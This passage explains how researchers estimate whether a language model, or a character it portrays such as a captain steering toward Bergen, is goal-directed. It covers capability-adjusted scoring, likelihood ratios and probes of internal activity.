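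A captain might also fail to recover because the model that writes him can't work out what he should do. The reversed order is a puzzle, and a weak model could get it wrong even while portraying a captain who wants to reach Bergen.

Everitt and colleagues allow for ability by comparing a model's performance on a task with the best it could do if it fully used the abilities it has shown elsewhere:

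goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its ability − random performance).

In tests run in spring 2025, most models scored below 1, where 1 means that a model fully uses its ability, as estimated from smaller parts of the task. For example, models took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job.

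The experimenter could ask the model directly, outside the story, which order would turn the captain's ship to starboard. Suppose the model answers correctly 90 percent of the time, random orders would work 50 percent of the time, and the captain gives the right order 80 percent of the time. His score is then (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75. If the model answered correctly only 55 percent of the time, the captain could hardly do better than chance, and his failures would be weak evidence about his aims.

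The same point follows from the likelihood ratio. In the disturbance where a captain would recover 60 percent of the time with a goal and 10 percent without one, a failure lowers the probability of a goal from 10 percent to about 5. If the model is so weak that a captain with a goal would recover only 12 percent of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 9.8 percent, and a recovery raises it only to about 12 percent.

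Poor performance can still be evidence of a goal if the target is hard to reach by accident. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. The agent description fitted its path about 100,000 times better than the device description, because simple reactions were very unlikely to lead it there at all.

Examining a network's internal activity could show whether a failure comes from a mistaken belief or the lack of a goal. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to read a model's internal activity as it crossed a grid. The probes recovered a rough map of the positions of the model and the goal, along with some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map, so an observer can check whether a wrong turn led toward the place where the model represented the goal.

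A similar probe might show whether the model still represents a captain as wanting to reach Bergen after the captain has stopped steering for it. Rajcic and Søgaard would reply that the researcher has to decide what counts as wanting to reach Bergen before training the probe.
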